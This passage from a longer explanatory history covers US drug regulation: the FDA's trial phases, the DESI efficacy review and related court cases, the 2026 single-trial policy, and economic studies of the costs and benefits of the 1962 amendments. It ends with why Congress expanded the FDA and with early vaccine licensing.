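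In January 1963 the FDA turned these provisions into detailed rules. Before shipping a drug for human trials, the company had to file a notice with its laboratory results, the names of its investigators and a plan of the studies. The rules divided the plan into three phases, which Congress had not mentioned. In phase 1, researchers gave the drug to a few people to find out how the body handled it and what doses were safe. In phase 2, they gave it to a small number of patients with the disease. Phase 3 was a larger trial to test safety and effectiveness in conditions close to ordinary medical practice. By the 1970s, Ascik reports, phase 3 typically involved a few thousand patients, and companies dropped most candidate drugs by early in phase 2.

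The order of the phases limits how many people a bad drug can hurt. If a drug damages the nerves of the first twenty patients, the company can stop before thousands have taken it.

For the first few years, a company could begin human trials as soon as it filed its notice. The FDA later added a thirty-day wait so that its staff could read the file first. Companies in the United States then had to notify the FDA and wait before starting a trial, and get its approval before selling the drug.

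### Control after approval

A trial of a few thousand people cannot reliably find a side effect that affects one user in fifty thousand. The 1962 law therefore required drug makers to keep records of patients' experience with an approved drug and to report them as the FDA directed, and it made failing to do so an offence.

Congress also made approvals easier to withdraw. The FDA no longer had to find that a drug was unsafe; it was enough that new evidence, weighed with the old, left its safety unproven. The Secretary also had to withdraw approval if new information showed a lack of substantial evidence that the drug worked. In either case, the maker could have a hearing first. If a drug posed an "imminent hazard" to the public, the Secretary could suspend its approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but could not delegate this power to the FDA's commissioner.

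Ascik notes that even with these powers, the FDA in 1978 could not order a company to do more studies after approval, and could limit a drug's distribution only by requiring a prescription. The FDA can now require such studies.

Under the new manufacturing standards, a drug counted as adulterated if its maker did not follow "current good manufacturing practice", even if nobody could find a defect in the drug itself. Companies had to register their factories every year, and the FDA had to inspect each one at least once every two years. For prescription drugs, inspectors could examine records and production controls as well as the building, but they could not demand financial data or prices.

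The FDA now took over the regulation of prescription-drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission, which kept its authority over advertisements for nonprescription medicines. Every prescription-drug advertisement had to give the drug's ingredients and briefly summarize its side effects, its effectiveness and when patients should not take it. The FDA could require companies to submit advertisements for approval before publication only in extraordinary circumstances.

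### The drugs already on sale

Congress had to decide what to do about drugs that were legal on 9 October 1962, the day before the law took effect. It treated them differently according to their history:

- Drugs from before the 1938 Act stayed exempt if their labels still made the same claims.
- Drugs that experts generally recognised as safe, and that had never gone through a new drug application, were exempt from the effectiveness rule as long as their labels did not change. This was the "grandfather clause".
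- Drugs with an application in effect under the 1938 Act counted as approved, but after two years the FDA could withdraw them for lack of evidence that they worked.

The last group took by far the most work. FDA staff later wrote that the law had ordered a review of every drug from 1938 to 1962. The Act did not explicitly order one, but it required the Secretary to withdraw a drug on finding that the evidence was inadequate, and the Secretary could determine that only by reviewing the evidence.

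The two years ended in October 1964, and the FDA had too few experts to begin the review. In April 1966 its new commissioner, James Goddard, asked for help from the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. According to the Academy's own account, *The Drug Efficacy Study*, it recruited 180 specialists and divided them into thirty panels, each covering a type of drug. Two of the panels together handled about 300 heart and circulation products, according to *Cardiovascular Drugs*, an editorial on the review.

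The panels read the makers' submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature, and drew on their own knowledge, but they did not run new trials. They judged each claim on a label separately, because a drug might work for one disease and not for another. The panels rated each claim effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. They also used "effective, but" for claims that needed qualification, and "ineffective as a fixed combination" for products that mixed several drugs without good evidence for the mixture.

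The Academy delivered its final report in 1969. By then the study had covered more than 80 per cent of the drugs on the market, and the FDA recorded its conclusion that both the evidence of effectiveness and the claims on labels were poor. Mintz (1969) reported in *FDA and Panalba* that makers could not support one or more of their claims for a significant proportion of products.

The FDA then had to turn the ratings into legal decisions, a process called the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, or DESI. It published its findings on each drug and gave the maker a chance to submit better evidence or ask for a hearing. If the evidence was still inadequate, the FDA withdrew the drug's approval.

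FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* includes figures on the review that the agency later gave Congress. The review covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use. The remaining 1,175 or so, about a third, had either failed on every use or were still waiting for a decision. A drug that failed was not necessarily useless, since some makers may have decided that an old product was not worth the cost of a proper trial. But doctors had been prescribing many of these drugs for decades without good evidence that they worked.

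### The fights in court

Upjohn's Panalba combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin, in one capsule. Patients who took it risked the side effects of both drugs, and doctors could not adjust the doses separately. The panels found no good evidence that such combinations worked better than a single antibiotic. When the FDA tried to take Panalba off the market, Upjohn sued. In 1970 a federal appeals court sided with the agency and ruled that a drug's commercial success and popularity with doctors were not substantial evidence. If the court had accepted popularity as proof, most of the drugs in the review would have passed.

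While companies were suing the FDA for enforcing the law, consumer and health groups thought it was moving too slowly. The American Public Health Association sued because drugs without adequate evidence were still on sale years after the panels had rated them. In August 1972, Judge Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the agency in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman*.

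The Supreme Court settled the main legal questions in a group of cases in June 1973. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, Hynson objected that the FDA had withdrawn its drug without a hearing. The justices held that the FDA could refuse a hearing if the maker's submission plainly contained no adequate and well-controlled study, but that Hynson had submitted enough to get one. The general rule mattered more than the result for Hynson, because full hearings on hundreds of drugs could have taken decades.

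The other important case concerned the grandfather clause. USV Pharmaceutical sold capsules, syrups and tablets made with an extract of citrus skins, and recommended them for conditions including bleeding, high blood pressure and ulcerative colitis. One of the Academy's panels found no proof that they worked for any medical use. USV offered no controlled studies and argued instead that the clause exempted its drugs.

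Seven of USV's nine products had gone through new drug applications in the 1950s. The company said it had in effect withdrawn those applications by 1961, when it wrote to the FDA that it no longer considered the products new drugs and stopped filing updates. The other two were copies that had never had applications of their own. If USV's arguments for both groups had succeeded, a maker could have avoided the effectiveness rule by claiming it had already withdrawn its applications, and a copy could have stayed on sale after the FDA had removed the original.

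The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Justice William Douglas wrote that the exemption covered only drugs that had never been subject to the new-drug rules, and that an application for one product also disqualified its copies, whoever made them. Makers had filed 43 applications for citrus extracts and related compounds, and Douglas saw no reason to think that any of the products worked better than the rest. He acknowledged that the FDA could have brought misbranding cases over exempt drugs, but called this slow and cumbersome. Under his reading, the exemption applied mainly to nonprescription medicines, which makers often mixed from old ingredients. Kefauver had complained in 1962 that these medicines were escaping the test. The FDA later examined them in a separate review, and consumers sued over delays in that review too.

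### Staff and money

Even after these victories, the FDA needed staff to use its powers. It had a field force of 239 in 1937 and only about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs in 1960. The Academy's 180 specialists outnumbered those officers by about fifteen to one, which shows how much more work the 1962 law created than the agency's own staff could do.

The FDA grew considerably afterwards. In 1978 Ascik gave figures of 3,800 employees and $128 million a year, though his wording does not make clear whether they cover the whole agency or only its work on medical products. At that time, the industry the FDA regulated had sales of $16 billion a year and marketed about 60,000 prescription products and 200,000 others. By another estimate, the FDA accounted for about 40 per cent of federal spending on consumer protection in 1977.

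By 1984, the FDA had still not finished the DESI review, more than twenty years after Congress had required proof that drugs worked. That year, after an unapproved vitamin E injection called E-Ferol was linked to the deaths of premature babies, a congressman asked the agency which other drugs were on sale without approval. Citeline's *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs* reports that the answer ran to 1,524 pages and included an estimated 1,800 prescription products still under the review.

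FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists five cases that are still unresolved, including one on amphetamines and two on versions of Donnatal, a stomach medicine that contains a barbiturate. Another case, on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen hormones, dates from 1976 and received a final decision only on 27 May 2026. The agency lets companies keep selling such drugs until it decides, so for old drugs delay still permits sale, as it did under the 1938 Act.

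The agency's staff can also shrink without a change in the law. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency carried out mass firings at the FDA in 2025, but none of the 1962 provisions had changed by July 2026. By then the agency was hiring thousands of people to fill critical gaps, according to Representative Diana DeGette, a Democrat who oversees it on a House health subcommittee.

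### How many trials does the FDA require now?

The 1962 definition is still in force, with one addition. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept a single adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", if the agency judged that the science justified it. Two trials remained the official norm, but the FDA moved away from it in practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 on, the most common number of supporting studies was one.

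On 18 February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his colleague Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default. According to BioPharma Dive, they argued that modern methods let companies and the FDA concentrate on designing one good trial. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter critical of the policy, replied that the change might matter less than it seemed. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials objected to how Makary and Prasad had made and announced the change.

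The case for a second trial is partly arithmetic. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce a result at least that good no more than one time in forty. Two independent trials of a useless drug would both succeed only one time in 1,600. The benefit of a second trial depends on what share of the drugs being tested work. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, ten of which work, and a trial detects a working drug nine times out of ten. With one trial each, nine useful drugs would pass, along with about two useless ones. With two trials each, about eight useful drugs would pass and almost no useless ones. The second trial screens out nearly all the remaining useless drugs, but it takes more money and time and rejects about one useful drug.

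In June 2026 the FDA put the new approach into the draft guide on substantial evidence. A company relying on one trial would usually have to meet one of two conditions. It could support an ordinary trial with strong outside evidence, such as successful trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Otherwise the trial had to be "highly persuasive", with a clear effect on an outcome such as death or irreversible harm and consistent results across different groups of patients. The FDA might demand a stricter statistical threshold than one in forty if scientists had little reason to expect the drug to work, and it might accept a looser one for a rare and deadly disease with no treatment.

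The draft also describes the advantages of a second trial, especially one with a different design, which is less likely to repeat a flaw in the first. A single trial may also prove that a drug works without including enough people to show that it is safe. FDA reviewers can therefore still recommend more than one trial. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, nevertheless describes the draft as making one trial the default.

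The guide would not bind the FDA or companies even in its final form, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in August, after Makary had left. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, reported that in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told DeGette that two other journal articles by Makary and Prasad were not agency policy. The article on single trials was not one of them. On 1 December the FDA had another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reported that some analysts expected no permanent head before the end of President Trump's term.

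## What did the stronger laws prevent, and what did they cost?

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, or by delaying or refusing one that would have helped people. Stricter rules let fewer bad drugs through but hold up more good ones, unless the regulator also becomes better at telling them apart.

Suppose ten new drugs are ready for sale, and the regulator must decide whether to hold them all back for another year of tests, without knowing how many are safe or how many lives each would save or take. Nine of them work, and each would save 200 lives in that year. The tenth has a hidden defect and would kill 1,000 people before anyone traced the deaths to it. Another year of tests would expose the defect and prevent those 1,000 deaths, but 1,800 other patients would die waiting for the nine good drugs. If the defective drug would have killed 3,000 people,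 the wait would be worthwhile.

The two groups of victims would also get different amounts of attention. The 1,000 people killed by the defective drug all took the same product, and reporters could find their families. The 1,800 would die of heart disease or infections, as such patients always had, and nobody could say which of them a new drug would have saved. This difference gave officials good reason to delay approvals. Seidman argues in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that Congress favours victims it can identify. He quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, as saying that hearings criticising an approval had become too frequent to count, but that he could not find one in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

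### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known attempt to weigh these errors, a study of the 1962 amendments. He started with annual counts of "new chemical entities", which are drugs with an active molecule not previously sold in the United States. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new products, such as combinations of older drugs, fell from 298 a year to 94.

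To find out how much of the fall the law had caused, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without it. He assumed that companies develop drugs in response to demand, after a delay, and he measured demand by figures such as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to project the number of new drugs after 1962. The actual numbers were far below the projection, and he attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

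He then put a money value on the law's effects. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a typical new drug would have started high and dropped as doctors discovered the truth. He compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs. He put the benefit of avoiding this waste at about $100 million a year. He estimated a loss of $300–400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition. This left a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

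These sums left out most of the effects on safety. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reports Peltzman's rougher guesses about those. Peltzman guessed that delays to especially valuable drugs caused a loss of $200 million, while fewer injuries produced a gain of less than $50 million. He thought Congress should repeal the amendments.

### Did he measure the benefit correctly?

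Peltzman's test is valid only if doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. Seidman pointed out that a doctor can learn little from experience without a large controlled experiment, because many patients recover anyway. A useless drug would therefore have passed the test if doctors kept prescribing it. Gieringer largely agreed with Peltzman's conclusion but doubted that sales could measure health benefits, since worthless patent medicines had often made their sellers rich.

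Peltzman also looked at ratings by hospitals, state welfare programmes and the AMA, which suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962. In the FDA's own review, up to a third of older products failed, but that review also covered combinations such as Panalba, while the ratings covered only new molecules. Both findings could be right if many of the ineffective products were combinations. New combination products also became much rarer after 1962.

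The FDA disputed the importance of the missing drugs, telling a Senate committee in 1973 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant fall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, agree with him on this point, noting that most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline. New chemical entities introduced from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20 per cent of prescription-drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5 per cent for those introduced from 1967 to 1971.

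### What else could explain the decline?

Peltzman's model included only two causes, demand and the law. The FDA pointed out that the decline had begun before the amendments took effect and that other countries had seen one too. Schmidt thought that companies had already made the easier discoveries. Better methods of detecting harm were also making tests more expensive, and companies might have adopted those methods even if the law hadn't required them to. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious. He thought that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", fewer adventurous drugs would have entered testing.

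Grabowski and his co-authors tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies faced the same scientific problems and the same fear of another thalidomide. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows the economists' figures for how many new drug molecules each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars, in 1963 prices, that it had spent on research about five years earlier.

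| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell to about a sixth of its starting level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen at the British rate, something specific to the United States cut it by a further half. By more detailed calculations, which gave a similar result, the 1962 amendments multiplied the research cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for more than a third, but not all, of the total increase. After Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, its productivity fell faster than America's.

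The authors meant their estimate to be cautious. They counted the British decline as unrelated to regulation, though the American law probably caused some of it, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market. But they had British figures for only two years before 1962, and an unusual year could have distorted the comparison. Even so, their estimate is better evidence than Peltzman's projection, because it allows for the other causes.

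The growth in the size of drug applications gives an idea of where the money went. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one drug in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes. Small companies found such costs hardest to bear. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

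### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that doctors could prescribe in the United States and Britain. According to Ascik, he found 82 new drugs that were available in both countries by 1973. Of these, 43 had reached Britain first, 25 had reached the United States first, and 14 had reached both in the same year. Another 77 drugs were available only in Britain, and 21 only in the United States. Critics called this difference the "drug lag".

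A longer list of drugs is not necessarily better, so in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974) Wardell also analysed whether Britain had gained or lost from its more permissive policy. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution, because American patients had avoided some side effects but British patients had benefited sooner from effective drugs, with little additional harm. Sodium valproate, a treatment for epilepsy, was available in France from 1967 but reached Americans only in 1978. The FDA could not have approved it much earlier, because no company agreed to run the necessary studies until 1974. Ascik blames the expected cost and delay for the companies' reluctance.

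At first the FDA denied that Americans were missing any important drugs. Henry Simmons, who ran its Bureau of Drugs, told senators in 1973 that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that lacked an adequate American alternative. Seidman notes that this claim was nearly circular, since the FDA itself decided whether a drug was known to be safe and effective. A year later Simmons's successor, Richard Crout, conceded that some of the missing drugs were more effective, safer or more convenient. He called any lag in important drugs an inevitable result of the law's standards but opposed repealing the law.

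Some of the delay came after testing ended. *FDA Drug Approval*, a 1980 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that approval took an average of 20 months. The FDA was responsible for 17 of those months and the companies for the other three. The law's basic deadline was 180 days.

### Beta blockers

The most famous example of the lag is beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain. The agency limited the drug's approved uses and was slow to approve newer beta blockers. Econlib attributes much of the delay to the agency's fear that long-term use might cause tumours.

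At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman replied that he was no pharmacologist, but he had mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, which suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take propranolol. Practolol soon became a difficult example for both sides. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) describes an international trial of 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks. The drug improved patients' prospects, but the researchers had to stop the trial early because it was causing serious reactions in the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen. Gieringer counted about 1,000 injury claims over practolol in Britain, about 100 of them severe.

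Wardell, in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, still argued in 1979 that practolol could save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors gave it to the right heart patients. In November 1981 the FDA approved a different beta blocker, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks. A trial published seven months earlier had shown that it worked, and the agency estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer calculates that roughly 4,000 to 5,800 people died for lack of the drug in those seven months. Counting from 1974, when the first evidence for this use of beta blockers appeared, he puts the number at 45,000 to 70,000.

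The smaller figure is based on a good trial, but it assumes that every suitable patient would have started treatment at once. The larger one also assumes that doctors in 1974 would have acted on much weaker evidence. For much of the delay, American pharmacies already stocked propranolol, a drug of the right type, and doctors could legally have prescribed it after a heart attack, though that use had no official endorsement. Gieringer admits this but argues that most doctors avoid unapproved uses. The delay probably led to many deaths, though far fewer than 70,000.

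### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. According to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency doctors, the fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and agreed to target dates for its decisions.

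Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the improvement to the fee laws. Reviews had already been getting faster. The GAO, which measured them differently, found that the average fell from 33 months in 1987 to 19 in 1992, as Oncology News International reports in *FDA Improves Drug Approval Times*.

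Researchers disagree about why the fees worked. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) summarise both sides in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. A 2003 study led by Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote *Reputation and Power*, found that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. It concluded that Congress could have achieved nearly all of the gain with ordinary public money. But Mary Olson found that the fees cut review times by 34 per cent even after she allowed for the extra staff and money, perhaps because the agency now depended on the industry for part of its income.

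The lag then disappeared by the measure critics had used most, the share of new drugs that appeared first in the United States. According to the emergency doctors' guide, that share rose from 2–3 per cent in the 1980s to 60 per cent in 1998. The FDA required proof of effectiveness throughout, so slow reviews must have caused much of the lag, although faster reviews did not make the trials any cheaper.

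Faster decisions could also let more dangerous drugs through. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access under the fee laws saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the loss from drugs submitted under these laws and later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life, which it called an extreme upper bound. On these figures, the benefits were at least three times the harm. But the paper converted the benefits from economic gains instead of counting patients who survived, and it left out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Forrest and colleagues also report evidence that the FDA approved many drugs just before its target dates and that these drugs later had more safety problems.

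### What did the laws prevent?

Thalidomide is the clearest case of a disaster that American law prevented. Gieringer estimates that the drug would have injured another 10,000 to 19,000 Americans if it had been approved. But the FDA held it back under the 1938 Act, so the case is weak evidence about the value of the 1962 amendments. More laboratory work might not have revealed the danger either, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reproduce the birth defects.

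Two other drug disasters of the 1960s largely missed the United States. In Britain and several other countries, about 3,500 children with asthma died after using inhalers that delivered concentrated isoproterenol. In Japan, clioquinol, a treatment for diarrhoea, killed about 500 people and left thousands blind, paralysed or otherwise disabled. Gieringer thinks the strong inhalers might have killed 8,000 people in the United States, but he gives the FDA little credit, because nobody had applied to sell them there and ordinary trials would probably have missed the danger. But the cost of an American application may have deterred the maker, in which case the law deserves some credit.

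He compares these harms with the harm from delay. From falling death rates between 1950 and 1977, and the opinions of medical experts, he estimates that delaying all new drugs by one year would cause 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths per decade. Each of the three disasters could have caused up to 10,000 American casualties, many of them not fatal. The comparison supports speed less strongly than it seems to, because most of the life-saving drugs behind his estimate came before 1962, and he assumes that a year's delay in approval postpones every later benefit by a year. That assumption may not hold for high blood pressure drugs, which were on sale for over a decade before public campaigns persuaded large numbers of people to take them.

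Waiting also let Americans learn from injuries in other countries, as they did with thalidomide. Gieringer points out that if every country had been equally cautious, the United States might have suffered the disaster itself. Part of the benefit of American caution therefore depended on other countries using new drugs first.

The amendments' most lasting benefit was probably better knowledge of which drugs worked. Patients stopped paying for the old products that failed the efficacy review, and some presumably received effective treatment instead. In a 1972 dissertation that Gieringer describes, the economist James Jondrow calculated that consumers saved more than the extra tests cost, but he did not count the cost of delay. Peltzman included it, but his estimate of the savings relied on his doubtful assumption about how quickly doctors learn.

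### Reputation and confidence

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that the FDA acts to protect its reputation with scientists, politicians, companies and the public, and that much of its power comes from that reputation. With that reputation, its approval can give doctors and patients confidence in a medicine they cannot test themselves. Honest companies benefit too, because buyers can distinguish their products from worthless ones. The agency's opinion also mattered to investors. Reason reports that in 1987 the biotechnology company Genentech lost a quarter of its market value overnight after a hint that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about its first major drug.

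The evidence on patients' confidence in new drugs is less clear. Gieringer concedes that a slow review may reassure the public, so that an approved drug spreads faster. But Peltzman found that early demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, though greater confidence should have raised it. Thalidomide had frightened people at about the same time, so his figures cannot show how the law itself affected confidence.

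Concern for its reputation can make the FDA faster as well as slower. Carpenter found in 2002 that media coverage and wealthy patient groups shortened reviews. Campaigners for AIDS drugs drew attention to the people waiting for treatment, and delay began to damage the agency's reputation too. The agency can also lose trust by approving a drug. In 2021 it approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease against the advice of its expert committee, and a congressional inquiry then criticised how closely it had worked with the manufacturer.

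### Recent evidence

Casey Mulligan, another Chicago economist, found in *Peltzman Revisited* that after Congress made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. He estimated that this gain outweighed the loss from weaker incentives to invent new drugs. He also calculated that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. These cases show that removing delay can be very valuable, but not that proof of effectiveness is unnecessary, because generics copy drugs that have already passed trials, and the vaccine makers ran large controlled trials before the FDA authorised their products.

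Few researchers have studied whether the FDA makes good decisions. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies from 1990 to 2025 on how factors other than clinical evidence affected approvals, and ten of them mainly measured speed. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* says the evidence for the agency's policies would not meet the standard it sets for approving drugs.

### The rule and the agency

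Almost all of this research is about the rule Congress made, and very little is about its decision to have the FDA enforce it. Peltzman compared periods before and after a change in the law, and Grabowski and Wardell compared countries with different laws. A new commission that demanded the same drug trials would have imposed much the same costs on companies.

Some evidence concerns how the FDA was run. Wardell called the requirement for proof of effectiveness reasonable in itself and blamed the agency's interpretation of it. By his account, an FDA reviewer in 1969 stopped the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin could prevent further heart attacks. Five years later, the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million study of the same question. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs thought enough drugs were already on the market, and the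 agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

The FDA corrected some of these problems without a new law. It changed the management of its heart-drug division in the 1970s. GAO (1981) found that reviews had become considerably faster after the agency communicated better with companies and gave important drugs priority. None of these studies compares the FDA with a new agency enforcing the same law. A new agency would also have needed enough reviewers, and it could have put an overcautious official in charge of heart drugs.

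## Why did Congress enlarge the FDA instead of founding a new agency?

Cavers, who helped draft the first bill in 1933, said the drafters had to revise the law within the existing administrative framework rather than design a new agency, even if they thought the framework too weak to protect consumers fully. The FDA would keep looking for violations, and the Department of Justice would keep prosecuting them. Cavers believed that a licensing system, run by a body that could write binding rules and decide cases itself, would have protected people much better if anyone could have made it work. But he was sure Congress would not have passed it, and he cited the long fight over the milder bill as proof.

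Cavers is a good witness to the group's instructions, but his view of what Congress would have accepted is harder to test, because the fight was over one bill and the drafters never proposed a licensing commission. By May 1938, after the elixir deaths, the Senate was willing to pass without debate Copeland's bill requiring approval of new drugs. Even then, Copeland gave the power to approve drugs to the Secretary of Agriculture, and so in practice to the FDA.

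The most active drafters also had jobs that made them unlikely to suggest replacing the FDA, whatever their instructions. They were three senior FDA officials, including Walter Campbell, and three department lawyers who worked only on food and drug cases. Three outside advisers joined them. Kefauver also started with the FDA almost thirty years later, when he asked its commissioner what the agency wanted in a new law. In the bargaining that followed, both sides seem to have assumed that the FDA would enforce whatever passed.

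### What the FDA already had

The FDA already had people and buildings all over the country. By its own account, its field offices had formed three districts with 16 laboratories since 1914. A new agency would have had to hire and train a similar force or take over the FDA's. This mattered in 1938 because the new-drug clause applied from the day Roosevelt signed the Act, so companies immediately needed somewhere to send their applications.

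But the FDA's head start was much greater in enforcement than in review. Its field force consisted of inspectors and chemists, and judging a new drug's safety also takes doctors and pharmacologists. Reason notes that regulators had often relied on the AMA's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to analyse drugs. The FDA developed its own review methods after 1938, with help from a favoured group of university professors and company researchers.

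The FDA's officials also knew where the old law failed, because they had lost cases under it. Cavers says that most of the ideas for the 1933 bill came from them and not from the outside advisers. Another law barred federal agencies from spending public money to influence Congress, so the officials publicised the gaps by exhibiting products they had no power to act against. A reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors", and angry attacks from the affected industries brought it more attention. In 1937 the FDA took reporters along on its search for the elixir, and its officials used the occasion to argue for a licensing system. A proposed new agency would have had no staff to campaign for it. But officials who list the gaps in their own powers are unlikely to suggest that another body should fill them.

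Keeping the FDA also saved some time. The drafters started in late March 1933 and wanted a bill before Congress by June. They soon found that they needed a completely new Act, not just amendments to the 1906 Act, so designing a new agency too would probably have made them miss the date. The bill then took five years to pass, so the weeks saved in drafting hardly mattered. The time saved after the elixir deaths mattered more, because Congress could add a section on new drugs to a bill that already had an agency to enforce it.

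The evidence that companies preferred an agency they knew is mixed. At the hearings in December 1933, many industry witnesses admitted that the old law needed amending but objected to replacing it, because they would lose the benefit of the court decisions that had settled what it meant. A new agency would have added to the uncertainty. But companies that knew the FDA did not necessarily trust it, and Cavers thought much of their opposition came from fear that officials would misuse the new provisions.

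Copeland's second bill, S. 2000, was meant to ease this fear. It would have created two committees, one on public health and one on food standards, and required the Secretary to get their approval for any regulation in their fields. The critics who had warned of a dictator showed little interest, and the committees were gone from the legislation by the end of 1936. On advertising, the makers of packaged medicines preferred the FTC, another agency they knew, which had less power over them.

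### What the choice cost

The FDA policed what farmers grew, but it belonged to a department that existed to help farmers. The same bill covered both drugs and food, so the apple growers' campaign over spray residues also put the drug provisions at risk.

The FDA was also used to acting after the event, and the 1933 bill mostly gave it better ways of doing so. Once Congress made it review new drugs, it proved quite willing to act in advance. According to Reason, by the 1950s FDA officials insisted on approving package inserts and marketing brochures before companies sent them to doctors, and demanded a whole new approval process for lower doses of drugs already on sale. The FDA's policing habits were therefore less of an obstacle than its shortage of doctors, which Kelsey and her colleagues still faced in 1960.

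Rivalry with the FTC was another drawback of enlarging the FDA, since it killed the 1936 bill. A new drug agency might have faced the same rivalry, because the FTC would still have had reason to defend its control of advertising.

The FDA's place in the Department of Agriculture was the easiest drawback to fix. In June 1940, two years after the Act, the FDA moved to the new Federal Security Agency, and in April 1953 it moved to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (FDA history). In the first move, the agency kept all its work except enforcement of the Naval Stores Act, a law about turpentine and rosin, according to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). After 1940 the FDA no longer answered to a department friendly to growers, and it enforced the 1938 Act as before.

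Later moves were less orderly. In 1968 the department put the FDA into the Public Health Service and transferred some of the agency's product safety work to a new Consumer Protection and Environmental Health Service, but two years later it dissolved that service and returned much of the work to the FDA. The department was renamed Health and Human Services in 1979. Through these changes the FDA kept its main task, and Congress gave it additional ones, most recently tobacco regulation in 2009.

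### Vaccines went to a different agency

Congress had required federal licences for some medicines long before 1938. In late 1901 thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after treatment with diphtheria antitoxin, a serum made from horses' blood. *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics* (Coleman, 2016) describes how the city's health department made the serum. A part-time bacteriologist, helped by a janitor, bled a horse that developed tetanus a few days later. The department had run out of older stock, so it put an earlier date on the serum and sent it out untested. Contaminated smallpox vaccine caused more deaths that autumn. In Chicago, diphtheria deaths rose by a third in November because parents refused the antitoxin.

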